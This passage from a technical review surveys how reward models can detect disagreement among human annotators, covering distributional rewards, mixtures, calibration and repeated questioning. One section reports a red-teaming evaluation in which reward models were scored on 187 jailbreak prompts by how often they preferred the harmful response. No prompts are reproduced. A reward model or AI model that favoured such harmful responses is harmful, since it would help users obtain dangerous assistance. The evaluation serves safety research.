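The method also gives a summary for a whole dataset, modelled on the explained-variance measure used in regression:

r² = variance of μ(a) across outputs / (variance of μ(a) across outputs + average of σ(a)²)

An r² of 1 means that the outputs account for all the variation in reward. When r² is lower, the model attributes the remaining share, 1 − r², to hidden context.

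Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where the hidden context is whether the annotator judged helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, the standard could be inferred from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour and the helpfulness prompts mostly did not. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

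The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the mixture, which revealed the conflict even though neither was given information about it. However, r² has no fixed scale across the models, since their values differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness labels. An r² of 0.53 came from conflicting standards in the mean-and-variance model, but from the single standard of the harmlessness labels in the categorical model. A developer can use one model to compare datasets but can't infer much from a single value.

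The second test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response higher. The researchers also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

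| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
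| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the value that a response's reward exceeds in 99% of draws. For a Gaussian it is μ − 2.33σ, so a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 scores −1.33, while one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 scores −0.20. Harmful responses to jailbreak prompts tend to have a high mean, because they are helpful, and a wide spread, because the harmlessness labels count against them. Without the quantile, both distributional models did worse than the single reward, so the improvement comes from using the spread to penalise contested responses.

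That penalty suits jailbreaks, where the cautious side is right, but it would do harm in the college-admissions example. The low quantile of the response with the Pell Grant information is −1, its value to high-income students, so a cautious chatbot would leave the information out, just as one trained on a single reward would. The developer can tell from the spread that annotators disagree about the response, but not whether to avoid it, offer it to some users or ask more questions.

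### What comparisons leave undetermined

The estimated spread also has no natural unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations of a Gaussian reward. A constant added to every mean cancels out in the formula above. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. A standard deviation of 2 in one model may therefore represent the same disagreement as 4 in another.

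Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number keeps their order, so it doesn't affect a program that only ranks outputs by spread. A single multiplier is enough for a robot whose movements can all be compared with one another. But chatbot comparisons nearly always involve two responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts without changing any predicted answer. This would keep the order of the spreads within each prompt but could change the order between prompts, which a question selector uses to choose which prompts to ask about.

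Most datasets also contain too few comparisons per prompt. A prompt with n responses has 2n − 2 quantities to estimate, not counting the two that comparisons can never determine, and only n(n − 1)/2 win rates to estimate them from. Estimating them therefore requires at least four responses, all compared with each other. With two responses, the spread depends entirely on what the network has learned from other prompts.

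Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with anchors, which are coarse quality labels for individual responses. Each label states whether the response is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a higher one τ₂, which amounts to calling it bad, middling or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals them, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + σz₁

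With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower one only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because each response has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation.

They trained models on four datasets in which several judges had compared each pair of responses, and used each response's share of the votes as the label. On MultiPref, the Gaussian model without anchors reached 73% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 72% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares. With anchors, it reached 78% to 82%. On HelpSteer3, both models without anchors scored 79%, and the anchored models scored 80% to 84%. Anchoring half of the responses in training worked nearly as well as anchoring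 all of them.

However, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from annotators, so some of the improvement may reflect information about quality that those models supplied and the baselines lacked. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 56% and 58%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59%. More importantly for detecting disagreement, one judge's label does not measure the share of people who would call a response good. Estimating q₁ and q₂ for a population would require ratings from many of its members.

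They found that the estimated mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated without anchors, and that anchors weakened this correlation. A program that chose questions about the outputs with the widest spread under an unanchored model would therefore partly be selecting outputs by their estimated quality.

### Separating disagreement from lack of knowledge

A wide spread of rewards can mean that people disagree or that the model has seen too little data of this kind. A question selector should treat these cases differently, since more answers from anyone will help with a lack of data but won't resolve a disagreement. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *PRISM* with a mixture of Gaussians. Their model has reward heads and a router like MiCRo's, but each head returns a standard deviation as well as a mean. Differences between the heads' means are supposed to represent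 conflicting preferences, while each head's standard deviation is supposed to represent uncertainty from having too little data.

In the first stage of training, the heads learn from ordinary comparisons. A head's chance of preferring one response is approximately the logistic function of

(difference in means) / √(1 + (π/8) × (sum of the two variances))

If the mean rewards of two responses differ by 2, a head with the smallest permitted standard deviation, 0.3 for each response, predicts an 87% chance that the one with the higher mean is preferred. A head with the largest, 5, predicts 61%. An answer that contradicts this prediction shifts the uncertain head's means only about a sixth as much as the confident head's. Heads can therefore be less affected by answers that do not fit them and specialise in those that do. The second stage trains only the router, using labelled descriptions of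 the standard, as in MiCRo.

On RPR, whose labels reverse when the standard changes, the heads split into two groups with strongly negative correlations between them. On HelpSteer2, where the standards are more compatible, the heads were mostly positively correlated. Average accuracy was 83.2% on RPR and 79.1% on HelpSteer2, only about one point higher than MiCRo's on each dataset. Most of the gain over a single reward thus comes from having several heads and a router. As in the MiCRo experiments, the conflicting annotators were simulated from labelled qualities.

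The evidence that the standard deviation measures lack of knowledge is weaker. The standard deviation was on average 25% higher on RewardBench, which the model had not trained on, than on HelpSteer2, which it had, as one would expect if it tracked unfamiliarity. But Zhou and colleagues also prove that when an answer contradicts a head's prediction, training increases that head's standard deviation. Contested questions regularly produce such answers, so disagreement can increase the standard deviation too. A better test would compare standard deviations between familiar prompts that divide people and unfamiliar prompts on which everyone agrees.

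PRISM has the same problem with independent draws. Its router combines the heads across every pairing, including those where one head scores the first response and a different head scores the second. The prediction can therefore be well below certainty even when two heads both score A higher.

### Matching the share of annotators

That problem disappears if the same reward function always scores both responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues build a weighted collection of reward functions, each of which ranks all the responses to a prompt, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who do. If 60% of users prefer the middle shelf to the bottom shelf, functions with 60% of the weight should rank it higher. The calibration error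 is the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over pairs.

Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even when the true shares are known, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. But a small collection can be approximately calibrated. Suppose k annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions are given equal weight. If a share p of all annotators prefers the first response in a pair, the expected squared gap between p and the collection's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some collection of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points. This proves that such a collection exists, but not how to construct it from anonymous data, which do not contain any annotator's complete reward function.

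Halpern and colleagues find such a distribution in practice by training the reward functions in sequence. The first fits the observed shares, and each later one fits the error that remains. After adding each function, they recalculate all the weights. They tested this with up to eight reward functions, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets had human annotators. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had about four per pair, and a set of Reddit summaries had between seven and eight. The fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, used ten sets of scores from models.

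On all four datasets, two to four reward functions together had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. This shows that a few consistent rankings can together reproduce much of the disagreement. The rankings were also distinct, and on MultiPref some pairs of reward functions were even negatively correlated. However, the comparison assumes that a single function assigns every vote to one response, which gives it a squared error of at least 0.0625 on a pair split 75 to 25. A Bradley-Terry model that predicted 75% would have no error on that pair, so the experiment does not show that the collection predicts vote shares better than an ordinary probabilistic reward model.

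Pairwise calibration can't represent indifference, whereas a single reward can't represent disagreement. Since every reward function must rank one response above the other, coin-flip answers from indifferent annotators produce an evenly split collection of functions, just as firm disagreement does. The observed shares can also mislead, because four annotators drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree one time in eight.

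Halpern and colleagues worry that the collection could include extreme reward functions, and they show how to remove those that disagree with the population much more often than the best single function does. But suppose 10% of annotators oppose the other 90% on every pair. The majority's reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 10% of the time, and the minority's 90% of the time. A rule that removed every function with a disagreement rate more than five times the lowest would remove the minority's function.

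### Using the spread to choose questions

Distributional reward models could give an active learner a signal that the single-reward model lacks. After 100 evenly split answers about the shelves, plus some comparisons with places everyone agrees on, a distributional model would have a narrow estimate of the mean reward but a wide spread of rewards around it. The learner could treat that combination as a reason to follow up.

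It should not simply ask about whichever outputs have the widest spread, or it would return to the same ones indefinitely, much as maximum entropy sampling does. Repeating the contested comparison with new anonymous users would not help either, for the reason given earlier. The first follow-up should instead compare the contested output with one whose reward people agree on. In the table of shelf comparisons, suppose the program considers "users are divided" and "users agree on 0" equally likely. One anonymous answer comparing the bottom shelf with the place worth −1 then provides

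H(0.75) − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.31 bits

about which is true. A second follow-up could put the same question to the same person again after a delay. Someone with a firm preference will usually repeat her answer, and someone who is indifferent or careless will often change it. This would also catch the case in which a wide spread reflects random errors, which the Gaussian model cannot distinguish from conflicting tastes.

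None of these four papers tests spread as a trigger for questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine high-variance outputs themselves or penalise them. Fang and colleagues use the spread to select safer responses, and Zhou and colleagues use it in training chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a related active learning paper, *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023), about cases in which annotators may disagree. To test the idea on reward models, an experimenter could give a single-reward program and a spread-triggered one the same number of questions, then compare how well each predicts the smaller group's choices.

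Such a program would also need a measure of how reliable its estimate of the spread is. Distributional preference learning produces one best estimate for each output, so an inaccurate spread based on three answers looks the same as an accurate one based on three hundred. A Bayesian version would keep a posterior over the means and spreads, and could use it to calculate the expected information gain about the spread.

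Even a perfect estimate for every output would not show which opinions belong to the same people. Suppose the robot's movements differ only in shelf and speed, and two populations each contain two groups of equal size. In the first population, one group wants the middle shelf and slow movement, and the other wants the bottom shelf and fast movement. In the second, one group wants the middle shelf and fast movement, and the other wants the bottom shelf and slow movement. If all these preferences are equally strong, every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both populations, because the two groups within each population have exactly opposite reward functions. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise shares, so no method can recover the true mixture from anonymous comparisons.

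The difference matters if the manufacturer wants to act on the disagreement. Two preset modes, middle-slow and bottom-fast, would satisfy everyone in the first population, but they would force every user in the second to choose between the right shelf and the right speed.

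## Whether the fault lies in the approximation or in the choice model

After 100 evenly split answers about the shelves, a single-reward program assigns high probability to users being indifferent. Most programs cannot compute the reward posterior exactly, so they approximate it with a simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian, which has only one peak. For a single linear reward, the exact posterior also has only one peak. The approximation therefore has not merged separate peaks for the two groups of users, and a better algorithm would not find the groups without a change to the choice model. Approximation errors matter much more once the model has several reward functions.

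### One linear reward

Let xᵢ be the features of the option chosen in answer i minus those of the rejected one, σ the logistic function and τ² the variance of the Gaussian prior. Then

log posterior = Σᵢ log σ(ω·xᵢ) − |ω|² / (2τ²) + constant

Moving away from any ω in a direction v of length 1, this function has the curvature

−Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)² − 1/τ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to answer i. No term in the sum can make the curvature positive, and the prior's term is always negative. Two peaks would need a valley between them, and the curve would have to bend upwards at the bottom of that valley, which it never does.

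Reversing an answer changes the sign of xᵢ, but the formula squares v·xᵢ, and p(1 − p) is the same for both answers. The curvature at a given ω therefore depends on which questions the program asked, not on how people answered them.

Computing the posterior more accurately would change very little. For the 100 shelf answers, the Gaussian approximation and the exact posterior both peak at zero, with variances of 0.0385 and about 0.0388. The groups are missing from both because the choice model has no parameters for them.

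### One neural reward

A neural network's reward is not linear in its weights, so the proof does not apply, and the posterior over the weights can have a huge number of peaks. Many of these peaks represent the same reward function, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Other peaks correspond to different reward functions, especially when there is little data.

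Developers often train an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty, much as ActiveUltraFeedback does. One might hope that some networks would side with each group of users. But if a share s of the answers favours the middle shelf, a network that predicts p has an average loss of

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = s, whatever the network's architecture. On an evenly split pair, a network that sided with one group and predicted 90% would lose 1.74 bits per answer instead of 1 bit. Over 100 answers, the difference is 74 bits, so training pushes every network towards 50%.

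The networks' remaining disagreement comes from limited data. With the variances in the earlier table, networks one standard deviation either side of the average would predict 45% and 55% for the contested pair after 100 answers, but 27% and 73% for a pair nobody has answered. The ensemble therefore flags the new pair. Zhou and Biyik's Gaussian belief over a network's parameters has the same limitation, and an exact posterior would still fit the pooled rate. Networks too small to fit all the data might fit it in different ways and disagree about contested pairs, but that would be an unreliable way to find groups of annotators. Training each network on a different annotator's answers would help reveal conflict between annotators, but it requires a record of who gave each answer.

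### Two reward functions

In a mixture model, each answer's probability is a sum over reward functions, and the logarithm of that sum can curve upwards. Myers and colleagues' example shows the consequences. It has two answers, one ranking 50 above −50 and the other ranking −50 above 50, and two reward functions with one weight each, ω₁ and ω₂. The reward difference between the items is 100 times the weight, so even a weight of 0.05 makes the preference almost certain.

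Let p be the mixture's probability of preferring 50, which is the average of σ(100ω₁) and σ(100ω₂). The two answers together have probability p(1 − p). If the weights have opposite signs and are not very close to zero, p is about one half and the product is about 0.25. If they have the same sign, p is close to 0 or 1 and the product is close to zero, because both functions make one answer likely and the other unlikely.

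The paper gives no prior for this demonstration. With the standard Gaussian prior from its experiments, 98% of the posterior lies where the weights have opposite signs. With a single linear reward, the posterior would instead have one peak at zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.018. The table, calculated from these formulas, shows how several approximations handle the mixture.

| Distribution over the two weights | Where it lies | Chance that both functions prefer the same item |
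|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Both regions with opposite signs | 2% |
| Independent Gaussian with the exact means and variances | Centred on zero, in every direction | 50% |
| Gaussian that also has the exact correlation | Centred on zero, stretched towards both regions | 28% |
| Laplace approximation | A narrow ridge through zero | 1% |
| Independent Gaussian from variational inference | Inside one region | 2% |

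The independent Gaussian centred on zero does worst. Each weight on its own has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, as it did before anyone answered. All the information from the answers is in the relation between the weights, which this approximation discards. It therefore puts half of its probability where both functions prefer the same item, which the answers have almost ruled out. It can also distort question selection. Asking the same question again would yield about 0.01 bits under the exact posterior but about 0.5 bits under the approximation, so the program would repeat the contested question, whereas the single-reward program would have dropped it.

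Variational inference usually fits the simple distribution by minimising its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior. That measure heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the best independent Gaussian covers one region and leaves out the other.

The Laplace approximation finds the posterior's highest point and fits a Gaussian to the curvature there. In this example that point is zero, because no pair of weights explains the two answers better than indifference, and the prior favours small weights. The resulting ridge correctly gives the weights opposite signs. It also makes them almost equal in size, although the two answers provide no evidence that the preferences are equally strong.

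With this prior, the two regions touch at zero, so the posterior does not strictly have two separate peaks, but rankings can create them. Suppose five people rank the three shelves from top to bottom and five rank them from bottom to top, and the model is an equal mixture of two reward functions, each with one weight for shelf height. The posterior then has peaks near (1.7, −1.7) and (−1.7, 1.7), each about 90 times as high as the point at zero. Any path between them must cross the line where the two reward functions are identical. On that line the mixture is a single-reward model, which fits these rankings best when it is indifferent between the shelves.

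A sampling method can represent both regions without assuming a shape for the posterior, but only if its samples reach both. Myers and colleagues compared one Metropolis-Hastings chain of 2,000 steps with 100 chains of 20 steps each. Both approaches took 2,000 steps in total and produced 100 samples, but the samples from the 100 chains were spread far more evenly between the regions. However, the number of short chains that end up in each region depends partly on where they started, and whether that matters depends on how the regions differ.

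### Swapped labels and different groupings

The two regions in the demonstration are mirror images that differ only in their labels, so no answer could distinguish them. A program that keeps only one loses nothing, because the expected information gain is the same with or without the second.

The samples do not need to cover every possible labelling of the reward functions. This is fortunate for larger mixtures, because five reward functions can be labelled in 120 ways and seven in 5,040, and Myers and colleagues draw only 100 samples.

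Keeping the mirror images can even cause harm if the program averages the weights over them. Each weight in the demonstration averages to zero, so both reward functions would appear to score every option equally. Myers and colleagues mention the posterior average as a possible estimate, but they measure errors using the most likely weights, pairing the learned functions with the true ones to minimize total error. Averaging predicted answers instead of weights also avoids the problem, since predictions do not depend on how the reward functions are labeled.

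Losing a peak is more serious when that peak represents a different grouping of people. Suppose the program cannot determine which population from the shelf-and-speed example it is querying, the one with middle-slow and bottom-fast groups or the one with middle-fast and bottom-slow groups. Each preference has the usual 90% consistency. Each pair of groups can be labeled in two ways, so the posterior has four peaks but they represent only two groupings.

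The program could ask a user to pick a favourite from all four movements. Under the first grouping, the favourite is middle-slow or bottom-fast 82% of the time, and under the second, 18%. If both groupings are equally likely, the answer provides 0.32 bits of information about which is right. A sampler or variational method that has found only one grouping would calculate that figure as zero, so the program may never ask the question that could reveal the error.

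Misjudging the balance between groupings is less damaging. If the first grouping really has a 90% probability but the chains split evenly, the program values the question at 0.32 bits when it is worth 0.12. At worst, it asks a question it could have skipped.

### Hedging against a wrong model

Better computation cannot add groups to a single-reward model, but a program can choose questions on the assumption that its model is somewhat wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues, whose cautious update appeared earlier, derive it from a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an adversary called "nature" picks whichever permitted process for the parameters and data yields the least information. The solution replaces expected information gain with a quantity called Sibson's α-mutual information:

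robust gain = α/(α − 1) × log Σ over answers of [average over ω of P(answer, given ω)^α]^(1/α)

As α approaches 1, the robust gain becomes the ordinary gain. A smaller α allows nature more freedom, and as α approaches 0, the robust gain of every question falls to 0. For α close to 1, the robust gain is approximately the ordinary gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the information actually gained. The experimenter therefore accepts a lower average gain in exchange for a more dependable one.

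The researchers tested the method on a simulated A/B test, which compares the success rates of two variants. The assumed model gave each variant a fixed success rate, but the simulation drew the rate at random around the value to be estimated. With random allocation of participants, the cautious update at α = 0.237 reduced the typical error from 0.109 to 0.090. Choosing the allocation by robust gain reduced it further, to 0.073. This is a useful improvement in estimating an average, but the method did not detect that the rates varied.

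The same limitation applies to the shelves. For each α, the table compares a fresh pair with the contested pair after 100 evenly split answers, using the same prior as before and the cautious update.

| α | Robust gain, contested pair | Robust gain, fresh pair | Fresh pair's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 bits | 0.13 bits | 19 times |
| 0.5 | 0.007 bits | 0.07 bits | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 0.005 bits | 0.016 bits | 3 times |

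Hedging narrows the gap but never puts the contested pair ahead. The method also has nothing to hedge against on this pair, since the single-reward model already predicts the unlinked answers correctly. The experimenter has to set α in advance, and Abdulsamad and colleagues leave open how to adjust it as data arrive.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) starts from the update instead. Its update multiplies the prior by e^(−λ × loss), where the loss measures how badly a parameter value fits an answer and λ controls how fast the program learns. If the loss is the negative log probability of the answer, this is the same cautious update, with λ in place of α. Other losses can give less weight to outliers. The paper's selection criterion, the Gibbs expected information gain, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the updated belief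 from the prior. The average weights possible answers by the exponentiated loss, so answers that look contaminated have less influence on the choice of question.

In one simulation, the program had to locate two objects from the strength of their signals. When some readings were corrupted, the robust method found both objects and the ordinary method did not. In another simulation, the program had ten questions to learn an agent's tastes from its choices between pairs of baskets. The outlier-resistant loss requires a differentiable likelihood, which this task lacked, so the researchers used the negative log probability with λ = 0.6. Errors were low both when the model was right and when it was wrong. But the test had only one agent, so it did not include conflicting tastes.

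For the shelves, the Gibbs gain at λ = 0.5 favours the fresh pair by a factor of about 12, much like the robust gain. The two criteria can still lead to different designs. In an A/B test with 100 participants and α = 0.147, Abdulsamad and colleagues' criterion assigned nobody to the first variant, while the original version of the Gibbs gain assigned 39 people. Barlas and colleagues have since normalised their criterion, so the two now agree for linear regression.

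An outlier-resistant loss, which discounts surprising answers, could make matters worse when groups differ in size. With a 60 to 40 split, it would discount the minority's answers more often than the majority's and push the estimate further towards the majority. This would treat the minority's answers like errors from a faulty sensor, even though they accurately report what those annotators want.

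To bring contested features back, a criterion has to compare the single reward with an alternative that includes groups. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* offers two such comparisons. Expected generalised information gain measures whether learning with the simpler model moves beliefs towards or away from the truth under the wider one, and it can be negative. But it requires both models to share the same unknowns, and a population with two groups has no single reward difference to learn. The discriminatory measure mentioned earlier avoids this problem because it compares only predicted answers, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the wider model's predictions and the simpler model's.

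The paper illustrates the discriminatory measure with a weight on a spring that may be attached to a second, unseen weight. Measuring only the visible weight's velocity gives the most information about its motion, but measuring a mixture of position and velocity makes the second weight easier to detect.

The robot example is similar if the groups disagree about shelves but all users like slow movements. A single reward can fit the separate shelf and speed questions perfectly, in which case both have a discriminatory value of zero. When users choose between middle-slow and bottom-fast, however, that reward predicts that 90% of answers will be middle-slow, while the two-group model predicts 74%. This question has a discriminatory value of 0.14 bits per answer. If the two-group model is right, about 30 answers would typically favour it by 20 to 1, even without any record of who gave them. But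 if the groups also held opposite views about speed, every pairwise question would split evenly under both models, so its discriminatory value would be zero.

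## Which kinds of answers can reveal subgroups

A model with several reward functions can find groups of annotators only if a divided population answers differently from a united one. Answers to a single pair never show such a difference when we don't know which answers came from the same annotator. If half of the users choose the middle shelf 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the pooled answers look like fair coin tosses, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Even 1,000 such answers don't change the relative probability of the two explanations.

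Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what else such answers leave open. They describe a question by three quantities:

- μ is the average answer, counting the first option as +1 and the second as −1.
- τ is the persistent disagreement, meaning the variance between annotators in their own average answers.
- α is the share of responses that would be "no preference", a tie or a refusal if the interface allowed it. When it doesn't, the model assumes that these people flip a fair coin.

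Unlinked answers reveal only μ. They are compatible with every τ and α that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For an even split, μ is 0 and τ can be anything from 0 to 1. The two groups of shelf users have average answers of 0.8 and −0.8, so their τ is 0.64. The table compares them with two other populations that split evenly.

| Population | Unlinked answers for the middle shelf | Same answer when asked twice | "No preference", if offered |
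|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, but picks a side each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed groups | 50% | 82% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the opposed groups, and a "no preference" button identifies the people without a preference. Distinguishing all three populations requires both. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where a rule using only unlinked answers did little better than chance. They generated the data from the model's own assumptions, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

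### Asking the same person twice

The 82% in the table is 0.9² + 0.1², the chance that a member of either group gives the same answer twice, if the two answers are independent given her preference. An indifferent person does so half the time. When the population really is divided, each annotator who answers twice therefore provides on average

0.82 × log₂(0.82 / 0.5) + 0.18 × log₂(0.18 / 0.5) = 0.32 bits

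of evidence for the division. Twenty annotators provide 6.4 bits, which typically turns even odds into about 80 to 1. These figures follow from the invented shelf rates, not from an experiment.

The strength of the evidence varies a good deal between samples of 20 annotators. Each repeated answer multiplies the odds of a split by 1.64, and each changed answer multiplies them by 0.36. If 17 of the 20 annotators repeat their answers, the odds of a split are about 200 to 1, but if only 14 do, they are about 2 to 1. About one sample in 20 would point towards indifference.

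The method does not need a choice model or a guess at the number of groups. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ equals the covariance between an annotator's two answers. τ is also twice the difference between how often two different annotators disagree and how often an annotator's own two answers disagree. For the shelves, those rates are 50% and 18%, so τ is 0.64. Three groups could produce the same τ, as could tastes that vary by degrees, so τ shows that lasting differences exist but not what form they take.

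Small groups are harder to detect. If 5% of users want the bottom shelf, the pooled answers favour the middle shelf 86% of the time. It takes about 120 annotators to distinguish this population from one in which everybody has that mild preference with odds of 20 to 1, compared with 14 for an even split.

For a fixed number of answers, asking fewer people more often provides more evidence of subgroups. Forty answers provide no evidence if they come from 40 people, 6.4 bits if they come from 20, and 12 bits if they come from ten. But ten people are a poor sample of a population, with a 60% chance that none of them belongs to a group making up 5% of it.

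The main threat to this calculation is that an indifferent person may remember her first answer and repeat it to appear consistent. If more than about 35% of indifferent users did so, the calculation would tend to indicate a split that does not exist. At 64%, indifferent users as a group would repeat their answers as often as the divided population. Always choosing the clip on the left has the same effect if the clips stay in the same positions.

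A developer can swap the two sides, put other questions in between and wait before asking again. But preferences can really change during the wait. The driver who was in a hurry on Monday may give the opposite answer on Tuesday, which lowers τ. If the developer asks her twice on Monday, her hurry counts as a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that persistent disagreement can reflect different readings of the task as well as different values.

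### Linking answers to different questions

Asking a different question about the same feature, rather than repeating the first, makes it harder for users to copy their earlier answer from memory. The program could first ask users to compare the two shelves with a slow arm, and later with a fast arm and a different grip. If the reward is linear and only the shelf differs within each pair, the probabilities and the 0.32 bits are the same as before. This assumes that the shelf matters equally at both speeds. Someone who wants the middle shelf only when the arm is slow, because a fast arm might knock the fruit down, would give opposite answers. Many such users could make a divided population look indifferent. Exact repeats don't need this assumption, so a sensible approach is to use both.

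Linking each person's answers about different features shows which preferences go together. Unlinked comparisons could not distinguish a population where users prefer either the middle shelf and slow speeds or the bottom shelf and fast speeds from one where these pairings are reversed. But if each person answers one question about shelves and one about speed, the two answers match the first population's pairings 82% of the time in the first population and 18% of the time in the second. Each person then provides 1.4 bits of evidence on average, so four people are typically enough for odds of more than 20 to 1 in favor of the correct population.

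Linked answers also matter to a developer who wants one policy for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a policy should maximise the average reward across types of user, which cannot be worked out from anonymous answers. The paper gives an example with three equally common types. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones and one slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win just over 50% of their comparisons with each of the others, so training on pooled answers promotes medium summaries, which no type strongly prefers.

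Shirali and colleagues can correct approximately for hidden annotator disagreement if every answer comes with a second one from the same annotator. An exact method exists if every type of user answers every question. But when that method trains the language model directly, without first fitting reward functions, it can use only the response pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no exact direct method can use the others. A developer who wants to learn from those as well has to train separate reward models.

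### Mirror-image groups and three-way choices

Without linked answers, a program can sometimes find the groups by asking about many different pairs. If users disagree about shelves but agree about speed, comparing middle-slow with bottom-fast exposes the disagreement. This method fails when the groups are mirror images of each other. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that if half of the annotators have reward weights β and the other half −β, answers split evenly on every pair, exactly as they would if β were zero.

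Groups whose preferences are nearly mirror images are also hard to detect. Suppose the second group's preference for fast movement is only half as strong as the first group's preference for slow movement, while their shelf preferences remain exactly opposed. A single reward fitted to the separate shelf and speed questions predicts that 57% of users will choose middle-slow over bottom-fast, but the true figure is 51%. Even with the exact answer rates for the two separate questions, the program would need about 370 answers to the combined question to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of two groups.

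Asking users to choose among three options can reveal subgroups whose preferences cancel out in pairwise comparisons. In the banana example, one half of users gains 2.2 in reward for each shelf higher the banana goes, and the other half loses 2.2. If each person names a favourite among the three shelves, the top and bottom shelves each get 45% of the choices and the middle one gets 10%. Indifferent users would choose each shelf a third of the time. A single reward that is linear in height cannot make both extremes popular. A more flexible one could, by giving the middle shelf a low reward, but it would then predict that the middle shelf loses 82% of its pairwise comparisons, when it actually wins half of them.

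One such choice per annotator is enough to recover the whole distribution of reward weights, according to a theorem from econometrics that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. The theorem requires the reward to be linear in known features and the options to vary enough. It also assumes unlimited annotators, so it doesn't show how many a developer would need.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different model, in which each annotator's rewards vary around a shared average and her rewards for different outputs can rise and fall together. The paper proves that pairwise answers cannot recover this model's parameters but best-of-three answers can. Unlike a model that draws each output's reward independently, this one can represent two groups that rate outputs A and B differently but all prefer A.

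*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) lists several answer formats that suffice to recover two groups without long rankings, provided there are at least four items. Annotators can give their top three in order, or their top two if others also answer pairwise questions. They can also just name a favourite from sets of two, three and four items.

### How many groups a ranking can separate

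Myers and colleagues chose rankings of six movements partly because of a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. It states that full rankings of K items, for K of at least six, generically identify a mixture of up to

⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

groups. The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. "Generically" means for all mixtures except a set with zero volume, which rewards and shares drawn at random would almost never hit. A second theorem shows where exceptions begin. When the K items are the only ones, some mixtures of (K + 1)/2 or more groups have a twin that produces exactly the same rankings.

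| Items ranked | Possible orders | Groups covered by the formula | Number of groups at which exceptions begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 720 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 6 | 5 |

The first two rows apply the formula below the theorem's range. In the last row, exceptions begin at five groups even though the formula covers six, because the formula allows for rare exceptions.

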